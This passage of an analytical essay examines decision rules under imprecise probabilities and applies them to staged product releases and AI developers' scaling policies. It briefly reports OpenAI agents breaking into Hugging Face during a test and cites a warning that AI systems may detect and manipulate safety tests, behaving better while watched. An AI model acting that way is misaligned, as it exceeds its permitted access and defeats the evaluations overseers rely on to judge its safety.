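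The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proved a general theorem of this kind in 2003. Their agent knows what evidence could arrive at each stage, applies maximin at every stage and updates prior by prior. Her set is closed and convex, and every function in it gives every possible observation a positive probability. If the set is also rectangular with respect to that evidence, she is dynamically consistent, meaning that if she would prefer *f* to *g* whatever she learned, she prefers *f* to *g* beforehand. Conversely, they proved that an agent whose preferences are dynamically consistent and satisfy their other axioms chooses as if she applied maximin to a rectangular set. Grünwald and Halpern note that the first result does not need convexity, since adding averages of functions to a set never changes its worst case.

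Grünwald and Halpern prove a related result for a single observation. If the set is rectangular, a plan that is best after every possible observation is also best beforehand. The reverse also holds if every probability function in the set gives every observation a positive probability.

One of their examples shows why the reverse needs this condition. An agent sees whether X is 0 or 1, then guesses whether Y is 0, 1 or 2, and loses $1 if she is wrong. One probability function in her set gives X an even chance of being 1, and if X is 1, it gives Y probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% of being 0, 1 and 2. The other function makes X certain to be 0. Both make the three values of Y equally likely if X is 0. Before she sees X, her worst case is the second function, under which she expects to lose 67 cents whatever she guesses. Maximin therefore ranks a plan to guess 0 if X is 1 equally with a plan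 to guess 1. But once she sees that X is 1, guessing 0 is clearly better.

The two theorems also concern different kinds of consistency. Dynamic consistency applies to every pair of plans and requires an agent's earlier ranking to follow her later ones. Time consistency, as Grünwald and Halpern call it, concerns only the best plans and requires them to be the same before and after the evidence arrives. Its weak form requires only that any plan that is best afterwards was also among the best beforehand.

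A case adapted from theirs has weak time consistency but not dynamic consistency. Someone tosses a fair coin in front of an agent who knows that a sealed box holds one marble, either black or white, and nothing else about it. Her set contains one function that is certain of black and one that is certain of white. After the toss, she may take a dollar ticket on either colour or choose between the tickets at random. Choosing with equal chances guarantees an expected 50 cents. It is among the best plans before the toss and is the only best one after it. Now compare two other plans:

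- Take black after heads and white after tails. Before the toss, the lowest expected value of this plan is 50 cents, because the coin does the randomising. After the toss it is nothing.
- Take black with a probability of 80%, whichever way the coin lands. The lowest expected value is 20 cents at both times.

The agent prefers the first plan before the toss and the second plan after it, so she is not dynamically consistent. She also lacks full time consistency, because the first plan is one of the best before the toss but not after it. Yet her choice after the toss still carries out one of the plans she judged best beforehand, so an agent can be dynamically inconsistent in how she ranks plans without choosing badly.

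A rule that ranks one option above another only when every function agrees does not need a special belief set to be consistent. Bastianello and colleagues report a result by Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci, who showed that such a rule is dynamically consistent if the agent updates prior by prior. In the two-coin case, every function ranks keeping the bet throughout above cancelling it throughout. After the first toss the functions disagree, so the rule ranks neither option above the other, and her earlier preference is not reversed. But she is also free to cancel, and so to lose $9. Maximin creates a conflict in preferences because it ranks options even when the functions disagree about them.

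Some rules that rank all options remain inconsistent even when the credal set is rectangular. Giang (2012), in *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief*, discusses agents who have no information. If such an agent's credal set contains every probability function, it is rectangular whatever evidence she expects. Leonid Hurwicz proposed that she should value an option at a weighted average of its best and worst results. With equal weights, a ticket that pays $1 if A and B are both true is worth 50 cents to her. A second ticket, which pays 56 cents if A is true and 1 cent otherwise, is worth 28.5 cents, so she prefers the first. If she learns that A is true, the first ticket is still worth 50 cents, but the second is now worth 56. If she learns that A is false, the first is worth nothing and the second is worth 1 cent. She will therefore prefer the second ticket whatever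 she learns about A, even though she prefers the first now.

Maximin avoids this reversal, but the total ignorance it assumes is a serious drawback. Giang observes that under any reasonable updating rule, an agent who starts with no information about a set of possibilities remains just as ignorant about those her evidence leaves open. She can rule possibilities out, but she never comes to think one remaining possibility more likely than another.

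### Beliefs that depend on the order of evidence

If the agent in the two-coin case replaces her credal set with its hull, her credence that the second coin will land heads ranges from 0 to 1 before she sees anything. The bet that wins $12 or loses $10 now has a lowest expected value of −$10, so she refuses it at once. She avoids the sure loss, as a sophisticated agent does, but without having to predict her own later choices.

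But she avoids it by discarding her knowledge that the second coin is fair. The hull includes a function that assigns probability 1 to that coin landing tails. She would therefore refuse even a bet that won $1,000 on heads and lost $1 on tails, although its expected value is $499.50 under every function in her original set.

The hull also depends on what she expects to learn first. If she will see the second coin before the first, the same construction keeps her knowledge that the second coin is fair and discards what she knows about the first.

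| What she expects to see first | Probability that the first coin lands heads | Probability that the second coin lands heads |
|---|---|---|
| The first coin | ½ | 0 to 1 |
| The second coin | 0 to 1 | ½ |
| Both coins together | ½ | ½ |

Her evidence about how the coins behave is the same in every row. Only the schedule for revealing them differs, and that schedule determines whether she will bet on a coin she knows to be fair.

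The schedule can reverse even a preference that all the experts share, as an example from Bastianello and colleagues shows. A government's experts agree that there is a one in three chance that global temperatures are only slightly sensitive to carbon dioxide, but they have no idea how to divide the other two thirds between medium and high sensitivity. One policy brings a benefit worth $10 if sensitivity is low, and another brings the same benefit if it is medium or high. All the experts value the first policy at $3.33 and the second at $6.67, so they prefer the second.

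Suppose the government will soon learn whether sensitivity is high. The probability that it is high ranges from 0 to 2/3, and the probability that it is low, given that it is not high, ranges from 1/3 to 1. The hull includes every combination of these values, so the overall probability of low sensitivity now ranges from 1/9 to 1. The lowest expected value is $1.11 for the first policy and $0 for the second, so maximin selects the first. If the government were instead going to learn whether sensitivity is low, the hull would add no probability functions, and maximin would still select the second policy.

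Bastianello and colleagues regard the reversal as a reasonable response to the ambiguity that the expected news brings. But if the government must commit to a policy now, maximin recommends one that every original expert thinks half as valuable as the alternative, because of news that the government cannot act on. Bastianello and colleagues also quote Ghirardato and his co-authors, who find dynamic consistency compelling only for comparisons that ambiguity does not affect. On that view, the government should not revise its beliefs merely to make all its preferences consistent.

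Rectangular sets restore the guarantee that free evidence never lowers the value of an agent's situation, as long as she keeps the same set. By choosing the best act after each result x, she maximizes every L(f | x), and therefore also the lowest weighted average of these values.

The result is less helpful if she can decide whether to receive the evidence, because she then has to know which set to use when comparing receiving it with not receiving it. In the two-coin case, suppose she uses the original set if the first coin will stay covered and the hull if she will see it. The bet is worth $1 to her with the coin covered, and she refuses it with the coin uncovered, so she would again pay up to a dollar not to look. If she uses the hull for both situations, she has no reason to pay, but she also refuses a favourable bet on a fair coin even when she will learn nothing about the other coin.

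### Whether the costs count against ambiguity aversion

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein think that problems of this kind discredit the whole approach. In *The ambiguity aversion literature*, they argue that anyone who treats choices like Ellsberg's as rational must accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs and aversion to information. An agent risks the first if she lets options she has already given up influence her choice, and the second if she foresees that she will abandon her plan. They also argue that what this literature calls "beliefs" has little to do with what economists mean by the term. Rectangular hulls illustrate this complaint well, since we do not ordinarily expect someone's opinion about whether a coin is fair to depend on which coin she will see first.

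Marciano Siniscalchi accepts that ambiguity has these consequences but denies that they are unreasonable. Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* explains them as trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. For instance, an agent who refuses free information may see its value but, like Odysseus, be unable to trust herself to keep to her plan.

The reply explains why an ambiguity-averse agent might sensibly refuse to look at the first coin. It doesn't show that her later choice is reasonable, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein can answer that under a good theory she wouldn't need protection from that choice. But the objection can't establish by itself that only precise credences are rational, because an agent with imprecise credences who follows a permissive rule may never be required to avoid information.

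Brian Hill, an economist and philosopher, argues that the usual definition of dynamic consistency is mistaken. Economists generally test an agent's plans against a set of possible observations that the economists have chosen. Hill thinks the test should use only the contingencies that the agent envisages and plans for. If she didn't expect to see the first coin when she made her plan, the plan doesn't cover seeing it, so a change of preference afterwards doesn't show that she planned inconsistently. On this view, rectangularity depends on the evidence an agent expects because consistency itself does. Hill also concludes that an agent will refuse free information only if it would disrupt other information she was expecting.

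This is a better defence of agents who are surprised than of the agent in the two-coin case, who knows from the start that she will see the first coin. By Hill's standard she still has to make her plan fit her later choices. If she uses the hull to do this, she must give up acting on the fairness of the second coin. His argument explains why her set may depend on the evidence she expects, but it does not make the functions in the hull any more plausible as descriptions of the coins.

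### Updates that depend on the plan

An agent who wants to keep her original set can change how she updates it, most simply by ignoring the evidence. In the two-coin case, if she ignores what she learns about the first coin, the bet is still worth $1 and she keeps it. Grünwald and Halpern assume that the agent's gains and losses depend only on Y. They prove that ignoring an observation X is then among the best plans beforehand if, for every probability the set allows for Y, the set includes a function with that probability on which X and Y are independent. The two coins meet this condition, since the set includes a function on which the tosses are independent.

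Sometimes neither ignoring evidence nor updating on it in the usual way is adequate. Grünwald and Halpern show this with a version of the Monty Hall problem. A prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. A contestant picks Door 1, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens an empty door from the other two. She may then stay with Door 1 or pay a small fee to switch to the other closed door. If the prize is behind Door 1, the host can open either Door 2 or Door 3, and she has no idea how he would choose.

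Let the prize be $1 and the fee 1 cent. Switching wins whenever the prize is not behind Door 1, so always switching is worth about 66 cents according to every function. If she ignores what the host does, she considers all three doors equally likely to hide the prize, so she stays to save the fee, which is worth 33 cents. If she updates prior by prior, the probability of Door 1 ranges from 0 to one half after the host opens either door. Under maximin, she then chooses at random between staying and switching, with about equal chances, which is worth about 50 cents. Neither method leads her to always switch, which was the best plan at the start.

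Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff developed updating rules that preserve the best plan in cases like this. Their agent may update only some of the functions in her set, selecting them based on the plan she adopted and the options she had at the time, so that continuing with the plan remains a maximin choice. This is weaker than full dynamic consistency because it protects only her chosen plan, not her ranking of the others.

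In the two-coin case, she planned to accept the bet and keep it. After the first coin lands heads, she can keep to that plan by dropping the functions that now give heads on the second coin a probability below 1/22, since these favour cancelling. Her credence in heads on the second coin then ranges from 1/22 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. The lowest expected value of keeping the bet is −$9, the same as for cancelling, so maximin permits her to keep it. After tails on the first coin, she drops a different group of functions for the same reason.

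The functions she must drop depend on the bookmaker's cancellation fee. If he charges $1 instead of $9, she has to drop every function that gives heads less than 9/22 after the first toss, which leaves a range from about 0.41 to 1. The fee is not evidence about the coin, so it is hard to regard this range as her opinion. It makes better sense as something she accepts for one decision, the way Lennertz's hiker accepts a probability of rain when deciding whether to take an umbrella.

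This method keeps the original set and the best plan but gives up separability. Two people who see the same coin land heads, hold the same bet and face the same offer to cancel it can still rank keeping and cancelling the bet differently because they had different options earlier.

### Storing the value of what did not happen

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, is meant for agents in environments too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly. Such an agent uses maximin over a set of hypotheses, but when she learns something, she also records what her plan would have earned if the evidence had been different.

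Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the update rule in a form that one can apply to the coins. Let L be what the agent has learned. She then values an act *a* at

V(a | L) = min over p in P of [ p(L) × Eₚ(a | L) + p(not L) × Eₚ(plan | not L) ]

An agent who updates prior by prior considers only Eₚ(a | L). The infra-Bayesian agent weights it by the probability that *p* gave to L, and adds a stored amount for the results that did not occur. This amount differs from one function to another, so it can change which function is the worst case. (A further step rescales the values so that a certain dollar is worth a dollar. It does not affect how she ranks her options.)

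Suppose the first coin has landed heads and the agent would have kept the bet after tails. The table gives each part's contribution, in dollars, for three functions in her set.

| How the second toss depends on the first | Keep after heads | Cancel after heads | Stored amount for tails | Total if she keeps | Total if she cancels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reverses it | −5 | −4.50 | 6 | 1 | 1.50 |
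| Independent | 0.50 | −4.50 | 0.50 | 1 | −4 |
| Always copies it | 6 | −4.50 | −5 | 1 | −9.50 |

Keeping the bet totals $1 under every function. The lowest total for cancelling is −$9.50, because if the second toss always copies the first, she has paid after heads to cancel a bet that would have won, and after tails she would have kept a bet that loses. Under maximin, she therefore keeps the bet. The stored amount preserves the hedge between heads and tails that prior-by-prior updating loses.

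The infra-Bayesian agent makes the same choices as a resolute agent, but for a different reason. A resolute agent keeps the bet even though its lowest expected value is now below that of cancelling, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent keeps it because her current valuation favours doing so.

The update does not by itself guarantee a good plan, because the stored amount depends on the plan she already has. If she would have cancelled after tails, the stored amount is −$4.50 under every function. Cancelling after heads then has a total of −$9, while keeping the bet has a lowest total of −$9.50, so she does best to cancel and loses $9 whatever happens. Each choice is best given the other, but together they form a terrible plan. To avoid this, she has to compare complete plans at the outset and store the value of the best one.

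She again gives up separability, and a small change to the example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the bookmaker offers to buy the bet for $11, but only after heads, so she would still keep it after tails. Selling after heads would contribute $5.50, and the stored amount could be as low as −$5, so the lowest total from selling is 50 cents. Keeping the bet has a total of $1. She therefore turns down $11 for a bet that can win at most $12 and may lose $10. She would refuse any price below $12. If he would also have made the offer after tails, her best plan would be to sell in both cases, so she would take the $11.

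An agent who has just seen heads could reasonably ask why money she might have won or lost after tails should affect her choice now. Elga's objection about Sally applies here, because the agent can no longer receive any of the stored amount. Infra-Bayesians can reply that the calculation gives the best guarantee against a single unknown probability function fixed before the first toss, as in the first of Grünwald and Halpern's two games. That gives an agent a good reason to want to be disposed to choose this way. Critics of resolute choice will still deny that it gives her a reason to refuse $11 once the coin has landed.

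### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal and colleagues built what they call the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent and tested it on four kinds of task. Three are bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, called arms, with unknown chances of a reward. They measure performance by regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best policy for the true environment.

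The researchers first checked the program by giving the infra-Bayesian agent a single probability function over its hypotheses. In four environments, its choices and regret exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts for a set with only one member.

In the second task, an unknown process could change each arm's chance of a reward in every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents used for comparison were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, so some chose the first arm and had a higher worst-case regret. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent also learns nothing in this task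 and would keep choosing the second arm however often the first did better.

The third task was Newcomb's problem. An agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $1. The opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to leave the transparent box, and nothing otherwise. Taking only the opaque box is worth more on average if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent switched policies at that point. The researchers had told it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the task tested its decision procedure, not its ability to learn.

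The last task, a bandit with a trap, is the most informative. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents did, and their probability was sometimes badly wrong. Some Bayesian agents always chose the arm with the highest expected reward. Others used Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true.

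| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Chance of a risky world it assumed | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, highest expected reward | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, highest expected reward | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
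| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, highest expected reward | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

When risky worlds were common, the infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesian agents that wrongly thought them rare, but no better than a Bayesian agent that had the right probability and maximised expected reward. When risky worlds were rare, its median regret was about 100 times that of the same kind of Bayesian agent. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which the infra-Bayesian agent typically chose the worse-paying arm 99 times to avoid a trap that was almost never there. But it had no catastrophes, while the Bayesian agents had three in every 200 runs. Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how probable the trap is and how badly the Bayesian agent might misjudge that probability.

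The program handles only small sets of hypotheses and finitely many outcomes, and its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In related theoretical work on bandits, Kosoy proves upper bounds on regret for an agent that must learn which credal set belongs to each arm. She measures regret against the best average reward the agent could have guaranteed if it had known those sets.

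The experiments also provide little evidence on whether the infra-Bayesian update prevents sure losses. None of the tasks requires an agent to form a plan, observe something and then decide whether to continue, as the two-coin bet does, and Aryal and colleagues leave such problems to future work. The comparison agents were all Bayesian. A maximin agent that updated prior by prior would have been more useful, because it would have separated the effect of storing unrealised value from the effect of caution.

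## Releasing a product in stages

A company that tests a product on a few users before offering it to everyone makes a plan, looks at some evidence and then decides whether to continue. The agent in the two-coin bet does the same, and a company with imprecise credences can go wrong in the same way. No published work seems to apply Elga's problem to release decisions, so the two cases below are only illustrations with invented numbers.

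### Staged release in practice

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes staged release as releasing a system gradually over a set period, with pauses to watch for misuse and study possible harms. An early example is GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI's account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), says that the company first published only the smallest version because people might use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts. It published a version with 355 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. It continued partly because it had found minimal evidence of misuse.

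Finding no misuse within a few months was good evidence of safety if misuse would very likely have come to light by then had the larger models been dangerous. It was weak evidence if the people OpenAI worried about were waiting for the full model or were hard to detect.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 to a gradually widening group of users. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that the company considered Astra much better at hacking than its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was also being especially careful because its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers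 to follow "in the coming days". 9to5Mac reported that business customers had to switch it on themselves. The version for paying customers refuses to write code that exploits security flaws, but vetted institutions can apply for the full set of defensive tools.

In November OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit such flaws. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*, in The Indian Express, reported that selected customers approved for advanced security work would get the model first, and the other approved customers would get it over the following weeks. These stages are short. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* says that substantial research on a system's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

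European law requires genetically modified organisms to be released in stages. Under the "step by step" principle in Directive 2001/18/EC, developers may reduce an organism's containment and increase the scale of its release only if an evaluation of the earlier steps' effects on human health and the environment indicates that they can take the next one. No one may put such an organism on the market without satisfactory field tests in the ecosystems it could affect. The default is therefore to hold the product back. The principle doesn't specify which results would indicate that the next step is safe.

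### A pilot that settles the decision

Suppose full release of a product is worth $10 million if it is safe and costs $40 million if it is harmful, counting harm to other people as well as the firm's profits. Holding it back for good is worth nothing. If the probability of harm is *h*, the expected value of release in millions of dollars is

10(1 − *h*) − 40*h* = 10 − 50*h*

so release is worthwhile if *h* is below 0.2.

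In the first case, the firm's credence that the product is harmful ranges from 0.05 to 0.3. The firm can run a free pilot, which will produce an incident with probability 0.5 if the product is harmful and 0.1 if it is safe. Updating prior by prior, it gets

P(harm | clean pilot) = 0.5*h* / (0.5*h* + 0.9(1 − *h*))

P(harm | incident) = 0.5*h* / (0.5*h* + 0.1(1 − *h*))

| | Probability of harm | Expected value of release ($ million) |
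|---|---|---|
| Before the pilot | 0.05 to 0.30 | −5 to 7.5 |
| After a clean pilot | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.4 to 8.6 |
| After an incident | 0.21 to 0.68 | −24.1 to −0.4 |

Without a pilot, a firm using maximin holds the product back, because release could be worth −$5 million. After a clean pilot, release has the higher expected value on every function in the firm's set, and after an incident, holding does. Maximin, E-admissibility and maximality therefore give the same choice after each result.

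Releasing only after a clean pilot is also the best plan before the pilot. Its expected value is 9 − 29*h* million dollars, which is at least $0.3 million, and no other plan has a lowest expected value above zero. Naive, sophisticated and resolute firms all follow it. The firm's credal set is not rectangular, but this does not make its choices inconsistent here, because the function that gives harm a probability of 0.3 is the worst case for this plan both before the pilot and after a clean result.

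### A pilot that leads to holding whatever it finds

In the second case, the firm knows from long experience that 15% of products like this one are harmful, so release is worth 10 − 7.5 = $2.5 million before the pilot. The firm also knows that a safe product gets through the pilot without an incident 60% of the time, but it doesn't know the probability *c* that a harmful one would. Suppose *c* could be anything from 0.2 to 0.9.

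A clean pilot is evidence of safety at the low end of this range but evidence of harm above 0.6, where harmful products pass more often than safe ones. This could happen if dangerous products behave better than safe ones while someone is watching. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which explains how the developer of the Claude models manages severe risks, warns that AI systems may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests.

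After the pilot, the probabilities are

P(harm | clean pilot) = 0.15*c* / (0.15*c* + 0.51)

P(harm | incident) = 0.15(1 − *c*) / (0.15(1 − *c*) + 0.34)

The firm's credence ranges from about 0.06 to 0.21 after a clean pilot and from about 0.04 to 0.26 after an incident. The pilot thus dilates a credence that was exactly 0.15, and both new ranges extend above 0.2, where release stops being worthwhile. The lowest expected value of release is −$0.47 million after a clean pilot and −$3.04 million after an incident, so under maximin the firm holds the product back either way.

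| Plan | Expected value ($ million) | Range | Best if *c* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release whatever happens | 2.5 | 2.5 | from 0.43 to 0.85 |
| Release only after a clean pilot | 5.1 − 6*c* | −0.3 to 3.9 | 0.43 or less |
| Release only after an incident | 6*c* − 2.6 | −1.4 to 2.8 | 0.85 or more |
| Hold whatever happens | 0 | 0 | never |

Every function in the set ranks the plan to hold whatever happens below the plan to release whatever happens. The two middle plans work like Elga's Bet A and Bet B. Their values add up to $2.5 million whatever *c* is, so at least one of them is always worth having, but a firm that considers them separately can find a reason to refuse each.

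Holding the product back gives up no guaranteed profit, unlike refusing both of Elga's bets, because a released product may still turn out harmful and cost $40 million. But the mistake is harder to detect, because the firm sees only one pilot result and makes only one decision, whereas Elga's agent turns down both bets in front of the bookmaker. Someone who watches the firm hold the product back after an incident will think it prudent, and won't see that it would also have held the product back after a clean pilot.

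The mistake becomes a sure loss if the example is changed slightly, so that the firm has to book the launch before the pilot and can cancel afterwards for $0.4 million.

| Firm | What it does | Result ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, maximin | books, then cancels after either result | loses 0.4 for certain |
| Sophisticated, maximin | does not book | 0 |
| Resolute, maximin | books and releases after either result | gains 10 or loses 40, worth 2.5 in expectation |
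| E-admissible, choosing step by step | books, then may release or cancel after either result | may lose 0.4 for certain |

The naive firm books because it values release at $2.5 million. It then cancels whatever the pilot shows, because the cancellation fee is $0.4 million and it now values release at −$0.47 million after a clean pilot or −$3.04 million after an incident. A fee of $0.5 million would have made it go ahead after a clean pilot. But if the other party could set the fee after seeing the result, it could charge almost $0.47 million after a clean pilot and almost $3.04 million after an incident.

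The sophisticated firm expects to cancel, so it never books. It would release the product at once without a pilot if it could, and would pay up to $2.5 million to avoid the evidence. A rule like the European one removes that option and leaves the firm with nothing. The resolute firm does best in expectation, but it releases the product even after an incident, when its own rule favours paying to cancel. The pilot is no use to it, because neither result would change what it does.

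E-admissibility allows the firm to cancel after either a clean pilot or an incident, because cancelling is best after a clean pilot if *c* is above about 0.89 and best after an incident if *c* is below about 0.40. But no single value of *c* makes cancelling best in both cases.

A firm that replaced its credal set with the rectangular hull would behave consistently. Before the pilot, its credence in harm would range from about 0.05 to 0.23 and the lowest expected value of release would be −$1.65 million, so it would hold the product back from the start. But it would have discarded its best-supported number, the figure of 15%.

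### Agreeing beforehand what a result means

After the pilot, people with different aims can each read the result in their own favour while staying within what the evidence allows. After a clean pilot, someone who wants to release the product can say that *c* is 0.2, so the probability of harm has fallen to 6%. After an incident, the same person can say that *c* is 0.9, so it has fallen to 4%. An opponent can swap the two values and put the probability of harm at 21% after a clean pilot and 26% after an incident.

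If they have to agree on one value of *c* before the pilot, neither can do this. At least one of the two results will favour release, since the values of releasing after each result add up to $2.5 million. This is true even if they choose the value arbitrarily and, like Lennertz's hiker, accept it only for this decision. If they choose 0.3, they will release after a clean pilot and hold after an incident. If they choose 0.5, they will release after either result, so they will see in advance that the pilot isn't worth running.

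The firm would do better to learn more about *c*. It could run the same pilot on products it already knows to be harmful and count how often nothing goes wrong. If it found that *c* was at most 0.43, every function would favour release after a clean pilot and holding after an incident, and the plan would be worth between $2.5 million and $3.9 million. Even lowering only the top of its range, from 0.9 to 0.84, would help, because maximin would then let the firm release after a clean pilot, and the firm would no longer carry out a unanimously worse plan.

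Who takes part in the pilot and who interprets its results also matter. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests a neutral "staged release board" to choose which people and organisations get early access to an AI model. This could broaden the range of uses they try, and auditors would have less reason to fear losing access over a critical report. The board could also record, before the pilot starts, how its members will interpret each possible result, although the paper does not propose this.

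Anthropic's experience counts against deciding too firmly in advance how to read test results. According to the change log of its policy, the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance in October 2024, because these may miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants. It now asks for a general argument that a model is safe, and concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. This change lets the company drop a bad test, but gives it less protection against reading results selectively. A compromise would be to fix the reading in advance but let someone with no stake in the release change it before the results are in.

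### Release thresholds as plans

A company that writes down which findings will make it stop is attempting resolute choice. Anthropic did this in September 2023, when it published the first version of its policy. The policy defined levels of capability its models might reach, such as the ability to help someone make biological weapons, and the safeguards each level would require. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time.

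Under the first version of the plan, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for instance if a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. Under the second version, it might also lower its safeguards if another developer reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

On February 24, 2026 Anthropic dropped the general commitment to pause. It now promises to delay in two situations. One is if it has, or will soon have, a model that could do or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. The other is if it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case it will match them before going ahead. It gave several reasons for the change:

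- The danger depends on what all developers do. If careful ones paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.
- Test results had been harder to interpret than the company expected.
- It might be unable to provide the most demanding safeguards without help from governments and other developers, and governments had been slow to act.

Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the revision, adds a reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*: the prospect of having to pause had started to distort the company's assessments of risk. Williams and Freund describe this as an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky also thinks that rigid commitments work well only if people can predict the future well enough to choose the right ones.

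The second reason on the list resembles the case where the pilot leads to holding, whatever its result. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Anthropic does not state its opinions as ranges of probability, and the evidence seems to have left its uncertainty unchanged rather than widening it. But it also had to act on a result that could support either decision.

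In May 2025 the company took the cautious option by switching on stronger safeguards. Maximin would recommend this when caution requires little sacrifice. Karnofsky expected caution at the next level to mean a pause that might last years, with no prospect of a test result that would clearly end it.

Plans of the kind Dougherty described bind an agent unless something unforeseen happens, so whether the revision was a failure of resolve depends on what Anthropic had not foreseen. The ambiguity of the tests seems to have surprised it. The behaviour of rivals is a weaker excuse. Karnofsky helped the research organisation METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and METR's first article about them already discussed what to do if other companies rushed ahead. He also says that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. If the commitment was a poor plan by the standards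 of 2023, resolute choice never justified it, because the theory requires an agent to keep to the best plan, not to any plan she has made.

Critics object mainly that Anthropic broke a promise. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argue that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. One says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and another says that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replies that he always expected large changes to such a new kind of policy, and that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom.

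In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepts that announcing the change early was better than breaking the commitment later. But he thinks the change makes trust and cooperation between developers and governments harder, and he fears that pointing to a worse competitor will become an excuse for almost anything. He quotes another critic, Oliver Habryka, who thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but should still answer for breaking its word.

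Habryka's position points to an important difference from Sally's case, where nobody else relied on the plan: other people relied on Anthropic's. A company that has made its plan public has a reason to keep it that doesn't depend on the value of resolve, though stronger reasons against keeping it can outweigh that one.

In decision theory terms, the new policy is closer to sophisticated choice than to resolute choice. Anthropic now promises only what it expects to carry out, and recommends the stricter measures to the whole industry. Williams and Freund had worried about losing the pause commitment, partly because an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger. They concluded that it is better for the company to be honest about what it will do than to make a commitment it would not follow. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and a threshold gives little protection if nobody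 expects a company to respect it.

Anthropic has kept revising its plans. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists four updates since February. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News (*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) reports that it had also delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, until January, to work on safety and security. Tahiti Infos (*Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*) adds that no incident had prompted the decision and that Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress.

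So a developer can pause without a rule that requires it. But outsiders can't tell in advance what will satisfy Amodei, or what would have led him to go ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the risk of losing control of AI depends partly on whether developers will hold a model back "when something looks wrong", which leaves open what counts as looking wrong. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was mistaken if Anthropic ever made a long and costly pause. Amodei calls the delays costly, though it is debatable whether six weeks is long. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz still judges the company's standards woefully inadequate.

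### Exploitation without a bookmaker

Nobody offers developers or regulators pairs of bets designed to take their money. The closest thing to a bookmaker is a business partner who collects cancellation fees, and to exploit the firm, that partner would need to know how it makes decisions. But other people can profit from those decisions without betting against anyone.

If a regulator follows maximin, a rival can keep a product off the market without showing that it is harmful. The rival only has to persuade the regulator to require a pilot whose results nobody can interpret. In the second case, that lowers the value of the regulator's decision from $2.5 million to zero. The demand will also look responsible, because asking for more evidence usually is. If the regulator has a rectangular set, it gives up on the product as soon as the pilot is announced.

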